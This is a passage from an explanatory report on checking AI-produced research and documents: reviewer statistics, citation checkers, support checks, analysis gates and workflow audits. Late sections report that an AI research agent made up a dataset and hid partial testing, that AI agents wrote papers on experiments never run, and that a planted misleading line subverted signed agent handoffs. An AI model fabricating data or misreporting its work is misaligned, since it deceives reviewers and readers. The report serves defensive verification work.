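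Even checking every reference can fail to catch a fake one. Topaz checked all the references in his commentary and still missed one that his chatbot had generated. CBS News adds that the fake reference also got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

### How much can a spot check find?

Suppose an AI-written report makes 200 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and a reviewer checks 20 claims picked at random. The chance that she finds none of the 10 is

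(180 × 179 × … × 171) ÷ (200 × 199 × … × 191) ≈ 34%

The first unsupported claim has a 180/200 chance of being among the 180 she skips. If it is, the second has a 179/199 chance, and so on for all ten.

| Claims checked | Chance of finding no unsupported claim | Found on average | Left on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 5 | 5 |

These figures assume that she recognises every unsupported claim she checks. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding none in a sample of 20 rises to about 60%.

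Finding no unsupported claims in a sample is weak evidence that a report is sound. Even if 26 of a report's 200 claims were unsupported, a random sample of 20 would miss them all about 5% of the time. A spot check is more useful for deciding whether to send a report back than for correcting it. One unsupported claim in a sample of 20 suggests about ten in the whole report, so deleting the one the reviewer found would leave about nine.

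### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose a reviewer checks every claim but misses half of the unsupported ones, so five of the ten get through. A second reviewer who also misses half, independently of the first, would reduce the five to 2.5 on average. But if both reviewers approve any citation with a working link to a page on the right topic, they will miss the same five.

If two reviewers each miss a share m of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a share m² + ρm(1 − m). With m = 0.5, they both miss 25% of the errors if their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 40% if ρ = 0.6, and 50% if they miss exactly the same errors (ρ = 1).

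Reviewers are likely to trust the same signs of reliability as each other, and models are good at producing those signs. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that polished prose, figures and citations become weaker evidence that the work is reliable as they get easier to produce. Numbers can also mislead reviewers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studies papers by AI research agents, in which a number can be real but come from a different run than the one the paper cites. Two reviewers who search the output files for the number will both find it and approve the claim.

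In the Swiss cheese model of layered defences, each layer has holes, and an error gets through only where the holes line up. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?*, in the Harvard Misinformation Review, applies this model to hallucination, with the training data, the training process and subsequent gatekeeping as the three layers. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers. The story was in the source material, the system didn't identify it as satire, and no filter stopped the answer. Shao attributes weak gatekeeping to tight budgets, the volume of output, and errors that are ambiguous or depend on context.

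All the human reviewers discussed here belong to Shao's last layer. Adding more of them helps only if they miss different errors. A librarian who looks up references and a pharmacist who compares doses with the current label make a better pair than two people who both check links. The layers also affect one another, because training that rewards fluent, confident answers can produce errors that reviewers are inclined to believe.

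### Does disclosing AI use help?

Many journals require authors to disclose their use of AI, which could help reviewers decide where to look more closely. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) examined 5,114 leading journals. About 70% had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. The estimated share of AI-written text grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

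Hardly any authors disclosed using AI. He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found a disclosure in 76 of them, or 0.1%. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when they estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. That ratio is rough because it divides an estimated share of text by a share of papers. Two thirds of the disclosures were in journals with a policy on AI use, but about 70% of the journals had one, so there is little sign that the policies encouraged disclosure.

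These numbers don't show that 40 authors broke the rules for every one who followed them. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, but a few journals collect them in cover letters or submission forms. They also couldn't distinguish passages written by AI from those where AI had polished the grammar, and they didn't know when each policy took effect. Some rules are also vague. Bradford, in The Scientist, reports a call for publishers to stop exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary.

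Better compliance with disclosure rules wouldn't show that anyone had checked the text. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) argues that these rules produce symbolic transparency instead of responsibility. An author can truthfully report using ChatGPT "to improve readability" and still submit a reference that ChatGPT invented in the process. A more useful statement would name the person who opened the cited sources.

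### Approvals passed between agents

When several AI agents share a job, one may approve information and pass it to the next. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a digital signature makes this handoff safer. In their system, one agent reads the user's request and lists each requirement with an exact quotation. Ordinary code signs the list and later compares the final decision with the list.

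In tests with a small open model under several kinds of attack, the signed lists cut the share of decisions that violated a requirement from 69.4% to 9.0%. But a signature protects a list only from changes made after signing. When Chen and colleagues inserted one misleading line before the list was signed, the violation rate rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with this model and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another. The signed list was already wrong in all these violations. A stricter test before signing blocked all of them, but with the first model it also refused 45.8% of harmless requests.

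The tasks were artificial puzzles about choosing settings, so the rates don't apply to scientific documents, but the limitation does. Suppose an agent reads tamoravine's label and passes on "50 mg" but omits that this dose is only for patients who are not on dialysis. Every later agent can confirm that the message arrived intact, but none will notice the missing restriction without going back to the label. The same is true of people who approve a document because a colleague signed it.

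### Who should answer for the claim?

Retraction Watch reports that the former journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara hold authors responsible for the whole paper. Most of the researchers in Xu and colleagues' survey agreed, at least about citations. There is a good argument for this view even when an author can't check every claim, because she decides how much to claim and can write a shorter report if 200 claims are too many to check.

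The argument for sharing responsibility is that one person's care isn't enough. Topaz had already checked his references, so warning him that he was responsible for them would have achieved little. He told Lin that publishers should run automated checks before peer review, and that the obstacles are institutional and financial, not technical. A publisher can check each submission once, so that authors and reviewers don't each have to repeat the work. Toolmakers also control faults that users can't easily see, such as a chatbot that adds a reference while polishing a text, or a "cite" button that returns the wrong title.

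Incentives are another reason not to rely on individuals. Liu, Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model in which papers that take little effort to produce increase reviewers' workload. Overloaded reviewers then judge by superficial signs, which rewards producing more of these papers. An author or reviewer who takes more care than the others does extra work and gains little. The model's numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real journals, but the mechanism is plausible.

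How much an author can fairly be blamed depends on what the check requires. One person can look up 40 titles, but reading 40 papers closely enough to confirm every claim is much harder, and an author can't be expected to notice a missing requirement in a field she doesn't know. It seems right to hold the author responsible for the text, and the institution responsible for giving reviewers the time, documents and expertise they need. Toolmakers should be responsible for changes their software makes without notifying the user.

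When several parties share responsibility for a check, each may assume that another has done it, so every check still needs one owner. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes that people check AI-produced research at four fixed decision points and record which decisions came from a person and which from the AI. In the hospital, such a record could show that the pharmacist compared the tamoravine dose with the current label on a given day, and that nobody had yet read the cited paper.

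## Which checks catch unsupported claims, and what do they miss?

Checking a cited claim involves four questions, each harder than the one before: whether the reference exists, whether its details are right, whether the source supports the claim, and whether the evidence as a whole does. The owner of a document can leave some of this checking to software, which handles the first two questions fairly well, but not well enough for anyone to act on its results alone.

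### Looking up the reference

The checker in *CiteAudit* works in stages, so that easy references cost little:

1. A model reads the PDF and splits each reference into title, authors, venue, year and identifier.
2. The program compares the reference with those it has already verified and passes a close match.
3. It searches the web for the rest and compares their details with the pages it finds.
4. It looks up anything still unmatched in Google Scholar, publishers' pages and DOI records. A reference that fails here too counts as fake.

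"Fake" includes real papers listed with a wrong detail, such as the wrong author. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a similar system.

*CiteAudit* tested its checker and several others on 3,356 references from real manuscripts, of which 467 were fake in this sense. Another test included 3,586 correct references from clean bibliographic databases.

| Checker | Fakes caught, real manuscripts | Correct references wrongly flagged, real manuscripts | Correct references wrongly flagged, clean databases |
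|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s own | 95.1% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 26.2% | 93.8% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 47.7% | 0% |

The team's own checker did best on real manuscripts, but the team also built the test. GPTZero, a commercial tool, wrongly flagged nearly half of the correct references. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

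The last two columns show that a single published score is a poor basis for choosing a checker. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on clean references but wrongly flagged 48% of the correct references from real manuscripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised fewer false alarms on the real manuscripts than on the clean references, so untidy formatting doesn't easily explain the difference. The paper describes the two test sets as consistent, but its statistical test covers only how many fakes GPTZero caught. It also reports that chatbots told to search didn't reliably do so, which may explain some of these differences.

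Checking a citation's details means comparing all of them together. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a study of 931 papers in which Rao and Callison-Burch found that the DOI was consistently the least accurate field. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes Ansari's count of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were complete inventions, 27 had some corrupted details and four had an identifier that belongs to another paper. The paper's argument that testing web links would catch every type seems wrong, because an identifier that belongs to another paper can lead to a working page. Software has to compare the title on that page with the cited title.

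*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) makes a sensible case for adding a third verdict to real and fake, for references that the search leaves unresolved. An author can correct a wrong year and an editor can reject an invented paper, but someone has to investigate an unresolved reference further.

Some publishers and conferences screen references, but there seem to be no published error rates for the publishers' own tools. The closest evidence comes from a check that *Nature*'s journalists made with Grounded AI's software. They examined only the publications it ranked as most suspicious, so their check doesn't show what the software missed among lower-ranked publications.

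### Why most alarms are false

Invented references, like retracted papers, are rare enough that even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms. At the 0.27% rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, a million references would include 2,700 invented ones and 997,300 real ones. A checker that catches 95% of the invented references and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones would raise 2,565 correct alarms and 9,973 false ones, so about one alarm in five would be correct.

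| Real references wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,565 | 997 | 72% |
| 1% | 2,565 | 9,973 | 20% |
| 5.2% (*CiteAudit*'s rate on real manuscripts) | 2,565 | 51,860 | 5% |

Catching every invented reference instead of 95% of them would raise the middle figure only from 20% to 21%. Reducing false alarms would help a publisher much more. False alarms were also common in the audit of language-technology conferences, where only a tenth of the papers the software flagged had an invented reference. Some false alarms are still useful because they point to real papers cited with wrong details, which an author should correct.

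Careful authors also get false alarms. If the errors are independent, a paper with 40 correct references has a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag at the 1% rate, and an 88% chance at 5.2%. At the higher rate, a journal that automatically rejected flagged papers would reject most sound papers with that many references.

A person therefore has to check every flag. *PseudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI research agents produce pseudoscience, gives a model instructions for checking references, which a person could follow equally well. The checker searches for the exact title, then for the DOI or other identifier, and cross-checks the result in catalogues such as Crossref and PubMed and on the publisher's page. One weak match isn't enough to confirm a reference if the title, authors, year or venue conflict. If nothing turns up, the editor can ask the author for a copy of the work.

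Checking the 12,538 flags in the middle row would take one person about 1,570 working days at the pace of the *GhostCite* team, whose members each checked roughly eight difficult citations a day. But a million references is about 25,000 papers, so there would be one flag for every two papers, which many journals could manage. At the 5.2% rate, there would be more than two flags per paper.

A second checker, run only on the flagged references, would cut the 9,973 false alarms to about 100 if it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a thesis or regional journal missing from one catalogue is likely to be missing from others too.

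### Reading the source

A support check has to find the right passage and then judge it. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does these separately. If it can get the cited paper's full text, it picks the ten paragraphs most similar to the citing sentence, narrows them to three, and moves a three-sentence window across them. A small model estimates how likely each window is to support or contradict the claim. If either probability exceeds 90%, the system stops there. Otherwise, a large model judges the citation several times. If fewer than 60% of its verdicts agree, the system labels the citation undecidable and shows a person the passages.

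Stopping early saves money but can miss relevant exclusions. Suppose the label for tamoravine, the invented drug from earlier, recommends 50 mg in one paragraph and excludes patients on dialysis in another. A window from the first paragraph fully supports "the dose is 50 mg", so the system could approve the sentence without checking the paragraph that contains the exclusion.

Many cited papers are behind paywalls. For each of these, BibAgent collects open-access papers that cite it, extracts what they attribute to it, and takes a weighted vote. The vote measures what other authors believe the paper found. If many papers had repeated a misreading of the 1980 letter on opioids, they could have outvoted a paper that read it correctly.

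According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, BibAgent's team reports near-perfect accuracy when the source is accessible and 66% to 80% when it is paywalled. Their test set contains 6,350 miscitations, 25 for each of 254 papers. A model wrote the errors, and a second model and human experts checked them. The team used a paper only if several strong models got all ten questions about it wrong when answering from memory. This is a good precaution because a checker then has to read the paper. But the set contains only miscitations, so it can't measure how many correct citations a system would reject.

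These systems probably perform worse on ordinary AI reports, since model judges did only moderately well on the kind of support test that Onweller and colleagues used. But false alarms are less of a problem here because miscitations are common. If a checker caught 90% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the good citations, about 65% of its flags would be correct at the 16.9% error rate that Baethge and Jergas estimate for medical papers. So far, mostly researchers use these systems, often to evaluate AI tools.

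### Does the evidence as a whole support the claim?

A study can fully support the sentence that cites it and still be weak. Models are poor at judging how strong a study is, as the tests against Cochrane's reviews showed. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes this decision away from the model, but only for findings that AI agents draw from brain scans.

Suppose the claim is that a brain region called the hippocampus is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. The agent writes a plan that fixes the comparison, the datasets and the conditions for passing, and the software locks the plan before anyone computes a result. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies five tests, or gates:

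| Gate | The claim passes if |
|---|---|
| Search history | The result is still significant after a correction for every test the agent tried |
| Confounds | The analysis accounts for any measured difference between the groups in scanning site, scanner, field strength or software |
| Power | The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect |
| Stability | At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree |
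| Replication | The effect has the same direction, with p below 0.05, in independent data |

Wei and colleagues could label 70 claims as supported or unsupported from the published literature. With all five gates, CONFIRM withheld 17 of the 19 unsupported claims (89%) but also 30 of the 51 supported ones (59%). Of the 23 claims it released, 21 were supported, but most of the claims it withheld were supported too, so a refusal was a much less reliable signal than a release. Because there were only 19 unsupported claims, the true rate at which CONFIRM withholds such claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 99%.

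Of the supported claims that CONFIRM withheld, 87% failed to replicate in the second dataset. The published effects may be false, or the second group of people may have been too small or too different to show them, so this result doesn't establish whether withholding the claims was correct.

A model judge that read the summary statistics also released 41% of the supported claims. It released four unsupported claims (21%) to CONFIRM's two, a small difference. The gap was much larger on 150 claims with deliberate flaws, where CONFIRM released none and the other methods released 23% to 38%. The other methods did worst when the patients and healthy volunteers came mostly from different scanning sites, so that a difference between scanners could look like an effect of disease. They released 79% to 100% of those claims, and the model judges did so even though they had the figures linking site to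 group.

Wei's team designed the flawed claims to break the kinds of rules CONFIRM enforces, so its perfect score isn't surprising. The judges' failure is better evidence, because they had the relevant information and still approved the claims.

The gates are strict enough that even good results may not pass twice. In a separate run where the agent planned its own analyses, 25% of the claims that CONFIRM had confirmed passed all five gates again on further data, compared with 3% of those it had withheld. The confound gate covers only measured confounders. Other fields would need their own gates, and the gates can't check a sentence in a literature review because there is no dataset to run them on. A reader still needs a systematic review to check that kind of claim.

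### Checking the workflow as well as the paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a run in which an AI research system called Agent Laboratory made up a dataset because that was faster, and another in which it tested its method on only part of the data. Neither resulting paper disclosed this, so a reviewer who read only those papers would have had no reason to object.

*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports how well a language model detected flaws in projects when given written rules for each type of flaw. The model scored 53.7% on projects it judged from the manuscript alone and 81.5% on those it judged from the manuscript, logs and code. Half of the projects were flawed, so the score from the manuscript alone was hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

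The accuracy and F1 scores imply that, with the full records, the auditor caught about 79% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged about 16% of the sound ones. The earlier version, which covered four types of flaw instead of five, reported a false-alarm rate of 30%. If one project in ten had a given flaw, between a fifth and just over a third of the auditor's flags would be correct, so here too a person would have to check them.

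The researchers had planted some of the flaws and given the auditor rules describing what to look for. The auditor might do worse on a flaw that nobody had anticipated, and it can't find anything that isn't in the logs. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require complete logs and code for research that AI systems carry out autonomously. That seems right, since the manuscript alone was nearly useless, but the study doesn't show how well human reviewers would use thousands of lines of logs.

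### When the checker is also a model

Suppose a model writes "the dose of tamoravine is 50 mg" because it learned the old dose in training. If the same model checks the sentence from memory, it will probably accept it. A model from another company may accept it too, because it was trained on much of the same text. Giving the checker the current label removes this error, so a checker should have to quote the passage it relied on.

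Other shared weaknesses remain even when the model has the source. Li and colleagues warn that a model may echo the framing of the citing sentence instead of testing it against the evidence. Wei and colleagues cite research showing that model judges favour longer answers and their own output. Both preferences could lead a judge to overrate a fluent, detailed paragraph that is unsupported.

A model may also flag a problem and approve the work anyway. In Liu and colleagues' BadScientist study, AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers. Sometimes a reviewer raised concerns about integrity but still gave a score high enough for acceptance.

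It therefore makes sense to use models to find and compare passages, and to leave lookups and decisions about what happens after a failed check to ordinary code or people. An organisation can test its checker by planting known errors in documents before the checker reviews them, much as Wei's team did with flawed claims. If the checker misses eight of 20 planted miscitations, its approval of other citations is weak evidence that they are correct.

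### A workable review gate

The table shows how a review gate could combine these checks for a hospital protocol on tamoravine, with the evidence for each part.

| Part of the gate | In the hospital | Tested or only recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | One pharmacist answers for every dose in the protocol | Recommended. Nobody seems to have measured whether naming a person reduces errors |
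| A passage recorded for each claim | The file stores the label's version and exact wording beside "50 mg", including the dialysis limit | Partly tested. Software can find and judge passages, but its effect on human reviewers is unknown |
| A rule for conflicts | The current label overrides older papers. If two current guidelines disagree, a senior doctor decides and the protocol records both positions | Partly tested. Version filters worked on software manuals, not hospital protocols |
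| A status check at release | On the day of release, software looks for retractions and newer versions of every source | Partly tested. Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers after it improved its retraction data |
| Authority to refuse | The pharmacist can stop the protocol, and a manager can't release it without her | Tested only in software |

Wei and colleagues tested refusal in software by giving CONFIRM a veto over an existing AI agent. The veto cut the share of deliberately flawed claims that the agent released from 23% to zero, and the agent kept every literature-supported claim it had accepted before. A veto is harder to give to people than to software, because a manager can pressure a pharmacist. American drug rules give a quality unit this authority, but Purolea's case shows that this doesn't ensure that anyone uses it.

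No study cited here tests the full set of checks together, but their design is based on failures that have occurred. The checks should run on the final file because later edits can add errors, as Topaz found. The author should record the passage supporting each claim while writing, when the source is already open, so that the reviewer can spend her time reading passages instead of looking for them. The reviewer should check every dose, but could sample the background statements if time is short.

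To notice a missing requirement, such as the kidney test after one week, the pharmacist also has to go through the label and the hospital's rules item by item.

A refusal should also identify the check that the claim failed and what would fix the claim, or the hospital may be left with no protocol. CONFIRM withheld a claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, because the analysis did not account for the software version used to process each scan. Once the agent added the version, the claim passed, and it held up in further data. When Wei and colleagues told a model which check a claim had failed, 17% of the revised claims tested on further data held up, compared with 7% when they told it only that the claim had failed. Even when told which check had failed, the model found a passing revision for only 11% of the withheld claims.
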